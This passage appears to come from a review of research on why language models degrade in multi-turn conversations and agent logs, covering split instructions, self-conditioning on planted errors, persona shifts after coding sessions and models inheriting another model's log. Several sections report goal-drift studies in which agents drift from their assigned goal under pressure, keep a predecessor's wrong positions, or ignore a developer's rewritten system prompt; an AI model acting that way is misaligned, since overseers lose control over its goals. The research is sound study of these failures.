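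Search is the exception, where GPT-5.5 lost 19 points. That figure comes from 100 questions, and GPT-5.5 did better when the user also revised details and switched tasks, which suggests that some of the loss is noise. The older GPT-5.1 lost only 4 points on the same questions.

Switching tasks remained difficult. When all three kinds of change occurred, each of the nine models lost between 16 and 23% of its maths score. Some agents also ran out of tool calls. GPT-5.1 fixed 72% of the software bugs from a single message but none in the changing conversations, because it used up its 100 calls per turn, mostly on searching through code. When every message restated exactly what the user currently wanted, GPT-5.5's score on database queries after a task switch rose from 65 to 75%, still below the 80% it reached from a single message.

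Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, repeated the original experiment on five older open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and found losses of at least 31%. They then trained the models in two stages to reduce these losses. The first stage taught a model to hold back its answer, or ask for what was missing, until it had enough information. The second adjusted the model's word choices at the end of a split conversation to match those it would make if it had received everything in one message. On maths problems, this training removed 75 to 100% of the gap between the split and single-message versions.

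No stronger model was involved in that second stage, so the model must already have had the ability. The loss looks like a habit that developers can correct, at least for short maths problems. None of these experiments included the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Length by itself

Conversations are unlikely to have produced different results in the 2025 experiment just because they are longer than single messages. Every task took fewer than 20,000 tokens, and most took fewer than 8,000, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had context windows of a million tokens.

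*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a control to separate the effect of extra turns from the effect of changed requests. In the control, the user gives the whole task in the first message and then sends neutral messages that change nothing, so the conversation has as many turns as one in which the user revises and withdraws requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 with the added neutral messages and 0.469 when the user kept changing the request. The extra turns lowered the score by about 0.04, and the changes lowered it by about another 0.27.

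Much longer inputs do reduce accuracy. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu and colleagues found that models use information at the beginning and end of a long input better than information in the middle. Laban and colleagues saw the same pattern across messages. In summaries written after eight batches of documents, 20% of the citations were to the newest batch and 13% to the first, but only 8% each to the second and third.

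In 2025 Chroma, which makes a database for AI applications, tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. According to *Literature Review*, a summary of the study, the researchers kept the question and the relevant passage the same while adding increasing amounts of irrelevant text. Chroma's *Context Rot* reports that models became increasingly unreliable as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as copying repeated words. Accuracy fell further when the added text included passages that resembled the answer. Chroma has a commercial interest in this result, since its product selects short passages for a model to read. But *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) similarly concluded that longer input makes models worse even when they find all the relevant information.

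The input length at which accuracy starts to fall depends on the model and the task. A study by the software company Databricks found that Llama 3.1 405B's accuracy began to fall at around 32,000 tokens and that smaller models declined earlier. These models all date from 2025 or before, so newer ones may well have higher thresholds. The two effects can add up for an agent with a log of several hundred thousand tokens.

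### Does it keep getting worse?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drift No More?* that models do not keep drifting further from their goal as a conversation goes on. They gave a test model and GPT-4.1 the same conversation and measured at each turn how much their next-token probabilities differed, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. In one task, a model repeatedly rewrote a passage under fixed rules while the user pushed it to break them. In another, it played a customer with a fixed goal in TAUBench, the customer-service test.

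Over eight to ten turns, the divergence moved up and down around a steady level. The researchers modelled the change from one turn to the next as

*D*(*t*+1) − *D*(*t*) = *a* + *b·D*(*t*) + noise

When *b* is negative, a high divergence tends to be followed by a lower one, and the expected change is zero at a divergence of −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B in the rewriting task, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. Reminders of the rules lowered this level to 17.6, but for Llama 3.1 70B the estimated level rose slightly with reminders, from 14.8 to 15.7. In the customer-service task, reminders reduced the average divergence of all three test models by 6 to 12%.

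The researchers interpret the negative *b* as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. But *b* would be about −1 even if each turn's divergence were random variation around a fixed average, and their estimates without reminders ranged from −0.96 to −1.43. The data support the claim that divergence did not grow over these few turns, but don't show that anything was pulling it back.

This conflicts less with the split-instruction experiment than it seems to. Dongre and colleagues gave the model its goal or rules at the start, so they tested whether it would hold on to a complete instruction. Zhang and colleagues' control did much the same, and scores barely fell there either. Divergence also measures how much a model's answers differ from GPT-4.1's, rather than whether they are correct. GPT-4.1 itself lost 38% of its score in the split-instruction experiment, so a model's divergence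 from it could stay constant while both got worse. Repeated changes to the user's request do have a cumulative effect. Tack and colleagues found that accuracy in maths kept falling as they added more changes.

### Four ways a log can do harm

*Managing Your Context is the Key to Successful Agents* (Breunig, 2025) names four kinds of context failure, and many developers have found the terms useful.

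| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | An error enters the log, and the model keeps relying on it | An agent playing Pokémon spends hours looking for an item it doesn't need |
| Distraction | The log grows so long that the model leans on it too heavily | Beyond 100,000 tokens, the Pokémon agent tends to repeat old actions instead of making new plans |
| Confusion | Irrelevant material affects the answer | A small model fails with descriptions of 46 tools and succeeds with 19 |
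| Clash | Parts of the log contradict each other | The split-instruction experiment |

The Pokémon player was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Breunig (2026), in *The State of Context Engineering*, explains that in the original game the player has to give a thirsty guard lemonade, but in a 2004 remake the guard wants tea. The agent became convinced it needed the tea.

Breunig classifies the split-instruction experiment as clash, but then names confusion as the cause. The figures he gives as o3's scores, 98.1 and 64.1, are percentages of its score with full instructions, from the control and the split conversations respectively. Poisoning and clash together describe the experiment best, because a model's early wrong guess enters the log and the user's later messages contradict it.

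In the pastry conversation, the model handled the clash well, replacing its guess of 85 calories per cinnamon roll with the correct 200 as soon as the user supplied the facts. But no message contradicted the croissant and the mille-feuille, and they stayed in the log. By then they were irrelevant as well as wrong, so they could reasonably be called confusion. Distraction is the one kind that doesn't fit, because the conversation had only six user messages.

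## How a model's earlier replies affect its next ones

The pastry conversation suggested that a model's early replies can make its later ones worse. Researchers have tested this by changing the model's replies in the log and comparing what it wrote next. Some inserted errors into the replies, and others removed the replies altogether.

### A running total with planted errors

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task with very easy steps. The model receives a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. The user then sends one word at a time, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

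The researchers first tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first word. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 words in more than half of its runs.

A turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on, because of either the growing length of the log or the mistakes in it.

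To separate the effect of earlier errors from the effect of a longer log, the researchers replaced the model's replies in the log with totals they had generated themselves, choosing what share would be wrong. They then measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. The log had the same number of turns each time, so any difference in accuracy came from the errors.

Even when the log contained no errors, its length reduced the models' accuracy, which was lower at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals in the log rose. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely next token, since a log full of wrong totals is most likely to continue with another one. Models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt for much the same reason.

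Larger models handled long logs better than smaller models did, but not logs with errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, all with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the log had no errors, but they too became less accurate as the researchers added errors to it.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With thinking switched on, they were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong, and their reasoning did not refer to those answers. The Qwen3 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but telling the Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not prevent the effect. When the researchers left the Gemma models' earlier reasoning out of the log, the models soon stopped reasoning, apparently because the earlier replies in the log contained none.

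Telling models to recheck their total at every turn gave mixed results, partly because they made new mistakes while checking. Showing them only the most recent turns worked better. That is possible in this task because a model needs only the latest total from its history. Real work usually requires more of the history than that.

### How errors add up over a long run

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *t* steps right with probability *p*^*t*. At 99% accuracy per step, about 37% of 100-step runs are flawless (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and half of all runs contain a mistake by step 69. At 99.9% accuracy, half contain a mistake by step 693. An improvement of less than one percentage point in a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long, which is the argument behind the title of Sinha and colleagues' paper.

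Self-conditioning doesn't change the 37% share of flawless runs, because they contain no errors for the model to imitate, but it raises the expected number of errors in the other 63%. Suppose the chance of an error starts at 1% per step, and each error in the log adds one percentage point to that chance at every later step. The expected number of errors after *t* steps is then 1.01^*t* − 1, compared with 0.01·*t* if errors were independent. After 100 steps the model has made 1.7 errors on average instead of 1, and after 200 steps 6.3 instead of 2.

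Declining accuracy reduces the number of flawless runs only if it also occurs in runs without errors, as it did in the experiment because of the runs' length. If accuracy fell evenly from 99% at the first step to 95% at the last, only about 5% of 100-step runs would be flawless.

In the running-total task, a single mistake usually makes the final answer wrong, so a second one makes little difference. Self-conditioning matters more in work where an agent can notice a mistake and fix it. For example, a coding agent often writes code that fails its first test, and it matters whether the failure makes the next attempt better or worse.

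### Failed actions in an agent's log

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, studied how failed actions in an agent's log relate to its success in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. An agent running on Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of the tasks when its log contained no failed actions, but only 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the log. Harder tasks could explain that gap, since they cause more errors and also end in failure more often.

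The researchers therefore paused runs partway through and made copies that differed only in the log, keeping the household and the agent's number of remaining actions the same. They inserted failed actions with error messages into some logs and neutral text of the same length into others. They also deleted real failures from some logs. The table shows how the success rate changed, in percentage points, when they made these changes a quarter of the way through a run.

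| Change to the log | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed actions inserted | −4.7 | −5.7 | −8.2 |
| Neutral text inserted | −0.9 | −3.8 | −5.6 |
| Failed actions deleted | +2.5 | +20.0 | (no result) |

Failed actions hurt performance more than neutral text did in every comparison, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. However, with three inserted turns, about two thirds of the loss came from the added length alone. The errors themselves have a real effect, but it is small compared with the 33-point gap in ordinary runs, so much of that gap probably reflects task difficulty. Deleting two failures helped far more, but it also shortened the log and could only be tested on runs with at least two failures.

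Agents also tend to repeat the exact command that has just failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) attributes this in small models to the command's text remaining in the log. Rewriting the error message had almost no effect, but when the software replaced the failed command with a description of what went wrong, none of the models repeated the command exactly. If the client makes this replacement before the model writes anything more, only the end of the log changes, so nearly all of the cache remains usable.

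Stronger models seem less likely to stick to their earlier answers. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), models answered questions about videos while the user supplied clues that contradicted their earlier answers. Fourteen open models repeated the refuted answer 29 to 65% of the time. Four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.3, did so 15 to 29% of the time.

### Removing the replies

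If earlier replies can do harm, a client could leave them out and send only the user's messages. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds between people and assistants such as ChatGPT. The conversations covered coding, maths, business, writing and other subjects. They tested three open models (Qwen3-4B, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-20B) and GPT-5.2.

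At each round after the first, the models answered the user's real message with the full log and with several reduced versions of it. One version replaced every earlier reply with the placeholder "[Response provided]", and another used a one-sentence summary instead. GPT-5 compared the answers and chose the better one or declared a tie. One of the researchers checked 80 of its quality judgments and agreed with 74.

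The table shows for how many of the four models each version was comparable to the full log, by the researchers' criterion.

| What the model received | Quality of the answer | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User messages and one-sentence summaries of replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Only the previous exchange and the new message | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User messages without replies | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
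| Only the new message | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Removing a model's earlier replies lowered quality modestly. Summaries often did better than the full log. They also made the typical answer about 25% shorter, because models that saw their full replies tended to repeat themselves. The shorter versions of the log used roughly an eighth of the context.

In the main experiment, the replies in the log came from the assistants in the original conversations, so the tested models were reading another model's words. The researchers also ran a version that addresses the question in the title more directly, with each model's own replies in the log. Leaving those replies out often made no noticeable difference to quality.

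The model's earlier replies mattered less than one might expect because many of the users' later messages didn't depend on them. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of these messages made sense on their own. Others referred only to what the user had said earlier. For example, one user asked for a design for a set of storage drives and then listed corrections, such as needing less capacity and wanting to reuse existing hardware. A model could write a new design from the request and corrections without seeing the first one.

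Another user asked for references to support a text and later complained, "The second one is not working." A model can't tell what "the second one" is without the reply that listed the references. It also needs its earlier reply when a user asks for a change to the third paragraph or asks why a particular line of code is there.

### Errors that carry over

Huang and colleagues also looked for places where an earlier reply had spoiled a later one, which they call context pollution. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 729 of GPT-5.2's answers and found it in 14.3% of them. In the most common type, the model kept using an earlier approach after the user had asked for something different. One user received code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, and then asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting that suited the UMAP code and introduced a bug. Without the earlier code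 in its log, it wrote the t-SNE version correctly.

As a check, the researchers replaced the earlier replies with random text of the same length and generated the answers again. The problem disappeared in every example they retested, all of which came from the three most common types. This rules out length as the cause, but the result was almost certain, since a model can't carry over a mistake that is no longer in its input. In one answer, GPT-5.2 apologised for its earlier replies, which it called "unrelated garbage text", so the role label was enough for it to accept text it had never written as its own.

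Removing a model's earlier replies helps more clearly when the user reveals a problem piece by piece. On 103 maths problems from the split-instruction experiment, accuracy partly recovered once the models could no longer see their earlier attempts. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for 48 tasks. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of them with its own replies in the log and 90% without them, while Mistral-7B went from 6% to 35%. The difference for Llama 4 Scout was smaller and could have been due to chance. Having said in earlier turns that it needed more information, Mistral often said so again after the user had supplied everything, which is the opposite problem from guessing too early.

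A model's earlier replies help in some conversations and hurt in others, so Huang and colleagues trained a filter to decide at each turn whether to include them. With the filter, the model kept over 99% of its full-log performance while using 87% of the tokens. Prompt caching may cancel out that saving, because it only reuses the beginning of a log if it hasn't changed, and each switch between including and omitting the replies changes it.

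### When the user accepts an offer

Kim and Koch (2026), in *How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?*, tested a case in which dropping the assistant's replies is bound to fail. In their artificial conversations, a user arranges a trip or a reservation and changes some of the details along the way. The assistant also makes offers, which count only if the user accepts them. The model must then report the final item, place and duration.

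Each conversation has two versions. In one, the user names the final item, for example a shuttle. In the other, the assistant offers a shuttle and the user accepts by referring to the offer's message number, without repeating the word. The client keeps all the user's messages and the last three messages of any kind, and drops the rest, which shortens the input by about 30%.

The shortened log contained everything the model needed in all 64 cases where the user had stated the value, but in none of the 64 where the user had accepted an offer. In those cases, the log kept the acceptance but not the offer itself, and Qwen2.5-14B reported all three details correctly in only 3 of them. When the researchers restored the missing offer while keeping the input the same length, the model was correct in 42.

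The experiment used small models from 2024 and prompts of at most 1,077 tokens. The second model, Mistral-7B, failed almost every case even with the full history, so only Qwen's results are informative. Qwen also did slightly worse on the direct cases when the researchers restored the offer, which it didn't need there, but that may be because the other messages changed position. Even a stronger model could only have guessed at the missing offer. People often accept offers by writing "yes" or "go ahead with that", so a client that drops replies needs some way to recognise those messages and keep the reply they refer to, or a summary that mentions the offer.

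The problem is worse for agents. In a chat, the user supplies most of the requirements, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls after a single user message, so nearly everything it has learned is in its own messages and the tool results. Removing these would leave it with less information than Claude Code had during the bug of spring 2026, which removed its reasoning from the context but left its actions.

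### Changes of character in long coding sessions

Earlier replies can also influence how a model talks about itself. Many chat models, when asked for their favourite programming language, answer that they don't have personal preferences. After a long coding session, some of them answer "Python" and explain why.

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured this using 57 real Claude Code and Codex sessions donated by 29 people. They copied the log at some point in a session, added an unrelated question, recorded the answer and discarded the copy so that one question could not affect the next. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler with the same length and pattern of turns.

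The main score comes from five questions, such as whether the model ever gets tired of helping with bugs and what it would redesign about itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated each answer from 0 to 3 without being told which log had preceded it. A 3 means the cautious answer an assistant usually gives, and a 0 means a personal claim with no reservation.

The researchers asked 23 models these questions at up to 12 points in one session of 9,643 steps. Seventeen models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the coding session than after the filler. The table shows a selection of the results, with changes calculated from unrounded scores.

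| Model | Score after filler | Score after coding session | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | −0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.38 | 1.67 | −0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | −0.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | −0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | −0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | +0.05 |

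Neither the company that made a model nor whether it reasons before answering predicted the size of the change. Opus 4.1 did not change, which Ding and colleagues regard as an important unexplained exception. This may be partly because it already gave personal answers after the filler and had little room to fall.

In September 2026 the researchers tested newer models on ten sessions. Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.20 points, more than any earlier model, while Claude Fable 5.1 changed by 0.16 and GPT-6 Astra by 0.01. So the effect has not faded consistently as models improved.

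The change usually came early and did not build up. Sonnet 4.5 showed it after a single step and Sonnet 4.6 by step 25. With Sonnet 5, which the researchers tested on the 57 sessions, the change was already present at the first measurement and shrank slightly afterwards. Compaction made no consistent difference.

Shuffled text from the same session, or text from an unrelated one, had about the same effect as the original text, so the particular events of the session mattered little. The models seem to respond to the general style of a working session. In the comparison of 23 models, Claude had written the session, so most of the models were picking up habits from another model's log rather than their own replies.

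The smaller changes depend on which model scores the answers. For Sonnet 5, the average change was 0.17 points when Sonnet 4.6 did the scoring, but when five models from different companies scored the answers, some of their scores showed a slight change in the opposite direction. The larger changes are more reliable. Scores from GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.6 on 250 answers showed almost the same drop for Haiku 4.5.

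### Whether the change does harm

A preference for Python is harmless in itself. To look for practical problems, Ding and colleagues asked models for a single command-line instruction with no introduction or formatting. Four Claude models broke this rule much more often after a coding session than after filler. Their answers were also much longer, and typical ones from Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1 were about seven to ten times as long. Software that passes the answer straight to a command line would fail on the extra text.

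The change of character probably did not cause the longer answers. Opus 4.1, whose character score did not change, gave some of the longest answers, while Haiku 4.5, whose score fell the most of the four, had the smallest increase in length. Both effects come from the coding session, but they appear to be separate.

The harm was also limited to loosely defined formats. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 for an exact one-word answer or piece of machine-readable text, the session had no effect. The session made no consistent difference on four new coding tasks, with three attempts each. The real log helped an agent continue work it had already begun, because it contained the file names and error messages needed for the next command. Ding and colleagues say their scores measure style and should not be used to call one model safer than another.

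The researchers also tried to reverse the change by inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens just before the question. The exchange contained a reminder that the model is an AI without aesthetic preferences and one example of a brief, correctly formatted answer. This raised Sonnet 5's average character score from 1.54 to 2.91, which is unsurprising because the reminder nearly gives the model the answers to the questions.

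On four kinds of strictly formatted output, Sonnet 5 followed the format 82% of the time after a coding session and 90% with the reminder. With an exchange of the same structure about converting units, which didn't mention the model's character, it followed the format 89% of the time. A few recent messages in the right style counteracted much of the long log's effect on how the model wrote.

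## A model that continues another model's log

Most of the models that changed character after a long coding session were reading a log that Claude had written. Models also continue another model's log in ordinary use when the model changes partway through a job, such as when a user switches to a stronger model, a router sends some turns to a cheaper one, or a company upgrades the model behind an agent. The new model receives the previous model's messages and tool calls under the label "assistant", as if it had written them itself.

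*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a predecessor's history and measured how they worked afterwards. The new models adopted the predecessor's working habits as well as the facts, and they copied weaker predecessors about as readily as stronger ones.

### Swapping the model between sessions

In the experiment, an agent works through a sequence of related tasks, one per session. Session *i* consists of a task *x*(*i*) and a trajectory *τ*(*i*), which contains the agent's reasoning, its actions, their results and its final answer. Each session adds both to the history:

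*h*(*i*) = *h*(*i*−1) + [*x*(*i*), *τ*(*i*)]

If the model changes after session *i*, the new one reads Φ(*h*(*i*)), where Φ is a transfer function that determines how much of the history it sees. Choi and colleagues tried three transfer functions, which passed on the whole history, removed only the old model's reasoning, or replaced each trajectory with a summary. For comparison, they used runs in which the new model had done all the earlier sessions itself.

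In the shopping environment, the agent buys one product in each of six sessions, and the products have to fit together and stay within a shared budget. In travel planning, each session adds a traveller whose wishes refer to the others' plans, and in web search, each session adds a condition to a question. The researchers used four models that expose their full reasoning: Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They switched models once, after about a quarter, half or three quarters of the sessions.

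To compare different habits, they calculated how far the new model Y had moved towards the old model X:

shift = [*v*(X→Y) − *v*(Y)] / [*v*(X) − *v*(Y)]

Here *v*(X) and *v*(Y) are the old and new models' averages, each with its own history, and *v*(X→Y) is the new model's average with the old one's history. A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the new model behaves like the old one. In shopping, the small Qwen model wrote 3.8 words per search query and the large one 8.2. With the small model's history, the large one wrote about 4.5 words, a shift of 0.85. With the large model's history, the small one wrote about 7.9, a shift of 0.94.

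### The habits that carried over

The table shows how far the large Qwen model moved towards the small one in shopping, depending on what it received.

| Habit | Small model | Large model | Shift with whole log | Shift without reasoning | Shift with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per search query | 3.8 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Queries that copy a product option's wording | 7% | 39% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
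| Sessions that repeat an identical query | 8% | 48% | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning steps that mention the budget | 46% | 60% | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Reasoning steps that state a plan | 90% | 46% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The large model also gave up more often when it worked from the small model's history, ending about 14% of sessions without buying anything, compared with 1% when it worked from its own. Models of similar ability copied each other too. The large Qwen model and Gemma get similar scores in shopping, and each moved almost nine tenths of the way to the other's query length.

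Completion rates changed along with the habits. The large model completed 62.1% of the remaining shopping tasks with its own history and 28.7% with the small model's. The small model's completion rate rose from 12.9% to 47.5% when it was given the large model's history.

Earlier mistakes could explain much of this without any copying, but evidently not all of it. A wrong purchase in the second session makes it harder to find a compatible product in the fifth, so Choi and colleagues looked separately at cases where both histories had the same successes and failures in every earlier session. The large model still lost 14.5 points, compared with 33.4 overall, and the small one still gained 23.5, compared with 34.6. These cases came from only 45 of the 150 shopping sequences, and two histories with the same successes can still differ in other ways.

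The habits seem to last as long as the old log stays in the model's context. Swapping in the large model after a quarter of the sessions still lowered its average over the rest. In web search, the logs grew so long that the software had to compact them, and most habits moved back towards the new model's own once a summary replaced the old log.

### Whole log, no reasoning or a summary

Removing the old model's reasoning reduced copying, and summaries usually reduced it further. Whether that helped depended on which model came first. The table gives the percentage of remaining tasks completed, averaged over the three environments.

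| Change of model | New model's own history | Whole log | Without reasoning | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen to large Qwen | 43.3 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Small Qwen to DeepSeek | 49.8 | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
| Large Qwen to small Qwen | 12.2 | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| DeepSeek to small Qwen | 12.2 | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Summaries recovered about a third of the large Qwen model's loss and about half of DeepSeek's. With summaries, the small model lost most of the benefit of a better predecessor. In web search, both Qwen models searched more after receiving summaries than they did with their own full logs, so some of the shift that remains with summaries may come from the format rather than the predecessor.

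### Why a model copies its predecessor

Only text passes from one model to the next. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains that a model can't use the intermediate values another model computed while reading, so it has to compute its own from the log. Any habit that carries over must therefore come from the log's text.

This probably happens because the label presents the old model's turns as the new model's own, and language models tend to continue patterns in their input, including their own errors. Models are also poor at detecting the substitution. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted text that contradicted Claude Opus 4.5's usual preferences into its replies, then asked whether it had written everything itself. It detected the insertion in only 9 to 35% of cases.

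However, the style of the text may matter more than its label. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that models internally represent text written in an assistant's style as assistant text, even when it is labelled as a tool result. If so, a developer can't reliably stop the copying by relabelling the old model's turns.

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined attention, which is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it writes a new one. As the log grew, models gave more weight to earlier assistant messages and about the same weight to user messages. They attended especially to tokens at the same position in earlier replies, as would be expected if they were using those replies as templates. Regularly clearing old turns raised Qwen3-8B's average score in eight environments from 54.4 to 68.9. Replacing the cleared turns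 with summaries gave 68.8, so the gain came from removing the old replies. These models were reading their own turns, but the same process would apply to a predecessor's.

The shopping results support this explanation over a general loss of ability caused by a poor history. When the researchers removed the reasoning from the log, habits of reasoning largely disappeared, but the wording of new queries remained close to that of the small model's queries, which were still in the log. A general loss of ability would not explain such a selective change. The exception is that the model mostly stopped repeating identical queries once the reasoning was removed, even though repeating a query is an action.

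### Measuring whether an agent keeps its goal

An agent can also drift away from the goal it was given. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift and measure it in a simulated investment firm. The system prompt sets the agent's goal, which is either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each available stock serves one goal or the other, so the agent has to choose. It then receives emails and news articles that put pressure on it to pursue the opposite goal but never order it to change.

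The drift score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of available money that the agent invests in the right stocks. If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2. A second score measures drift through inaction, when the agent temporarily pursues another goal and then fails to sell the stocks it bought for that goal.

With a prompt that only stated the profit goal, the four tested models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. Returning from a temporary goal was harder. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing one for only 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs. Drift through inaction was generally larger than drift in purchases.

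Arike and colleagues also tested whether the length of the log caused the drift. They replaced the temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token, and most drift scores fell sharply. When they replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that the agent was imitating its earlier replies, but an agent that answers in random strings can't trade, which counts as complete drift. The researchers call the result only suggestive.

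The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the worst, GPT-4o mini, also continued each other's logs. Claude now made some wrong purchases, and GPT-4o mini did better. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but they are a reason to test whether a reliable agent stays reliable when it continues an unreliable agent's log.

### Taking over a drifting log

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this in the same environment with newer models. They used a simpler score. When all the money is invested, it equals the share in the wrong stocks, so an agent can return to zero by selling them. When the models worked alone under pressure for 30 steps, only GPT-4o mini drifted, and every newer model stayed at zero apart from minor fluctuations.

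The researchers then gave the newer models the log of one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from profit towards low emissions, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been reliable on their own, generally moved further from the goal. Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking on usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it.

In a harder version, GPT-4o mini first followed an instruction to pursue low emissions for 16 or 32 steps, then had ten steps in which it should have returned to pursuing profit. After that, the newer models took over. The table shows which of them consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten steps.

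| Model | After 30 steps under pressure | After a 16-step temporary goal | After a 32-step temporary goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | no | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | no | yes | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | no | no | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | no | no |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | no | no | no |
| Qwen3-235B | no | no | no |

Many of the failures in the last two columns were partial. The models put new money into profitable stocks but kept the ones GPT-4o mini had bought, although the system prompt told them to use the whole budget. They had inherited a portfolio as well as a log, so their scores partly reflect reluctance to undo a predecessor's work.

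A general tendency to obey users over system prompts doesn't explain the pattern either. Menon and colleagues put one goal in the system prompt and the opposite goal in a user message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, yet it was among the models most affected by GPT-4o mini's log.

A model's own log can have the same effect when a developer changes its instructions. The researchers had models maximise profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking consistently kept maximising profit. With thinking, Claude usually switched, and in one run it wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" It had in fact been following the original prompt, which the researchers had since replaced.

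The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. After GPT-4o mini's log from the pressure test, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, which may have made recovery easier. (Drift in this case meant treating the sickest patients first, so a low score is not obviously good behaviour.)

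### Routers and upgrades

A router changes models repeatedly, and Choi and colleagues imitated this by alternating two models over four blocks of sessions. In the last three blocks of shopping, the Qwen pair completed 45.6% of the tasks when the large model had started and 23.5% when the small one had, even though the large model handled two of those three blocks in the second case. Some of the difference must come from the small model's early purchases, but a router that starts with the cheap model and switches to the expensive one later may lose much of the expensive model's benefit.

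Summarising only the weaker model's sessions, and only when the stronger model took over, raised the two scores to 50.3% and 32.3%. It did better than passing on the whole log in all 16 comparisons.

In ordinary chats, switching models can make a difference within a single turn. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write every reply except the last, which a second model wrote. On a test in which the user keeps adding formatting rules, the effect ranged from a loss of 8 points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from GPT-5-nano, to a gain of 13, when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. On questions about a text, switching within the GPT-5 family made almost no difference. They recommend recording which model wrote each turn and running old conversations through a new model before upgrading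 to it.

When a model is upgraded in the middle of a project, a stronger model usually takes over from a weaker one. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this switch, and of the reverse, using the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The new model always kept the edited files, but the researchers varied what it received from the log. The table shows the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7. Each half of the table counts only runs that lasted long enough for a switch, so the scores for each model working alone differ between the halves.

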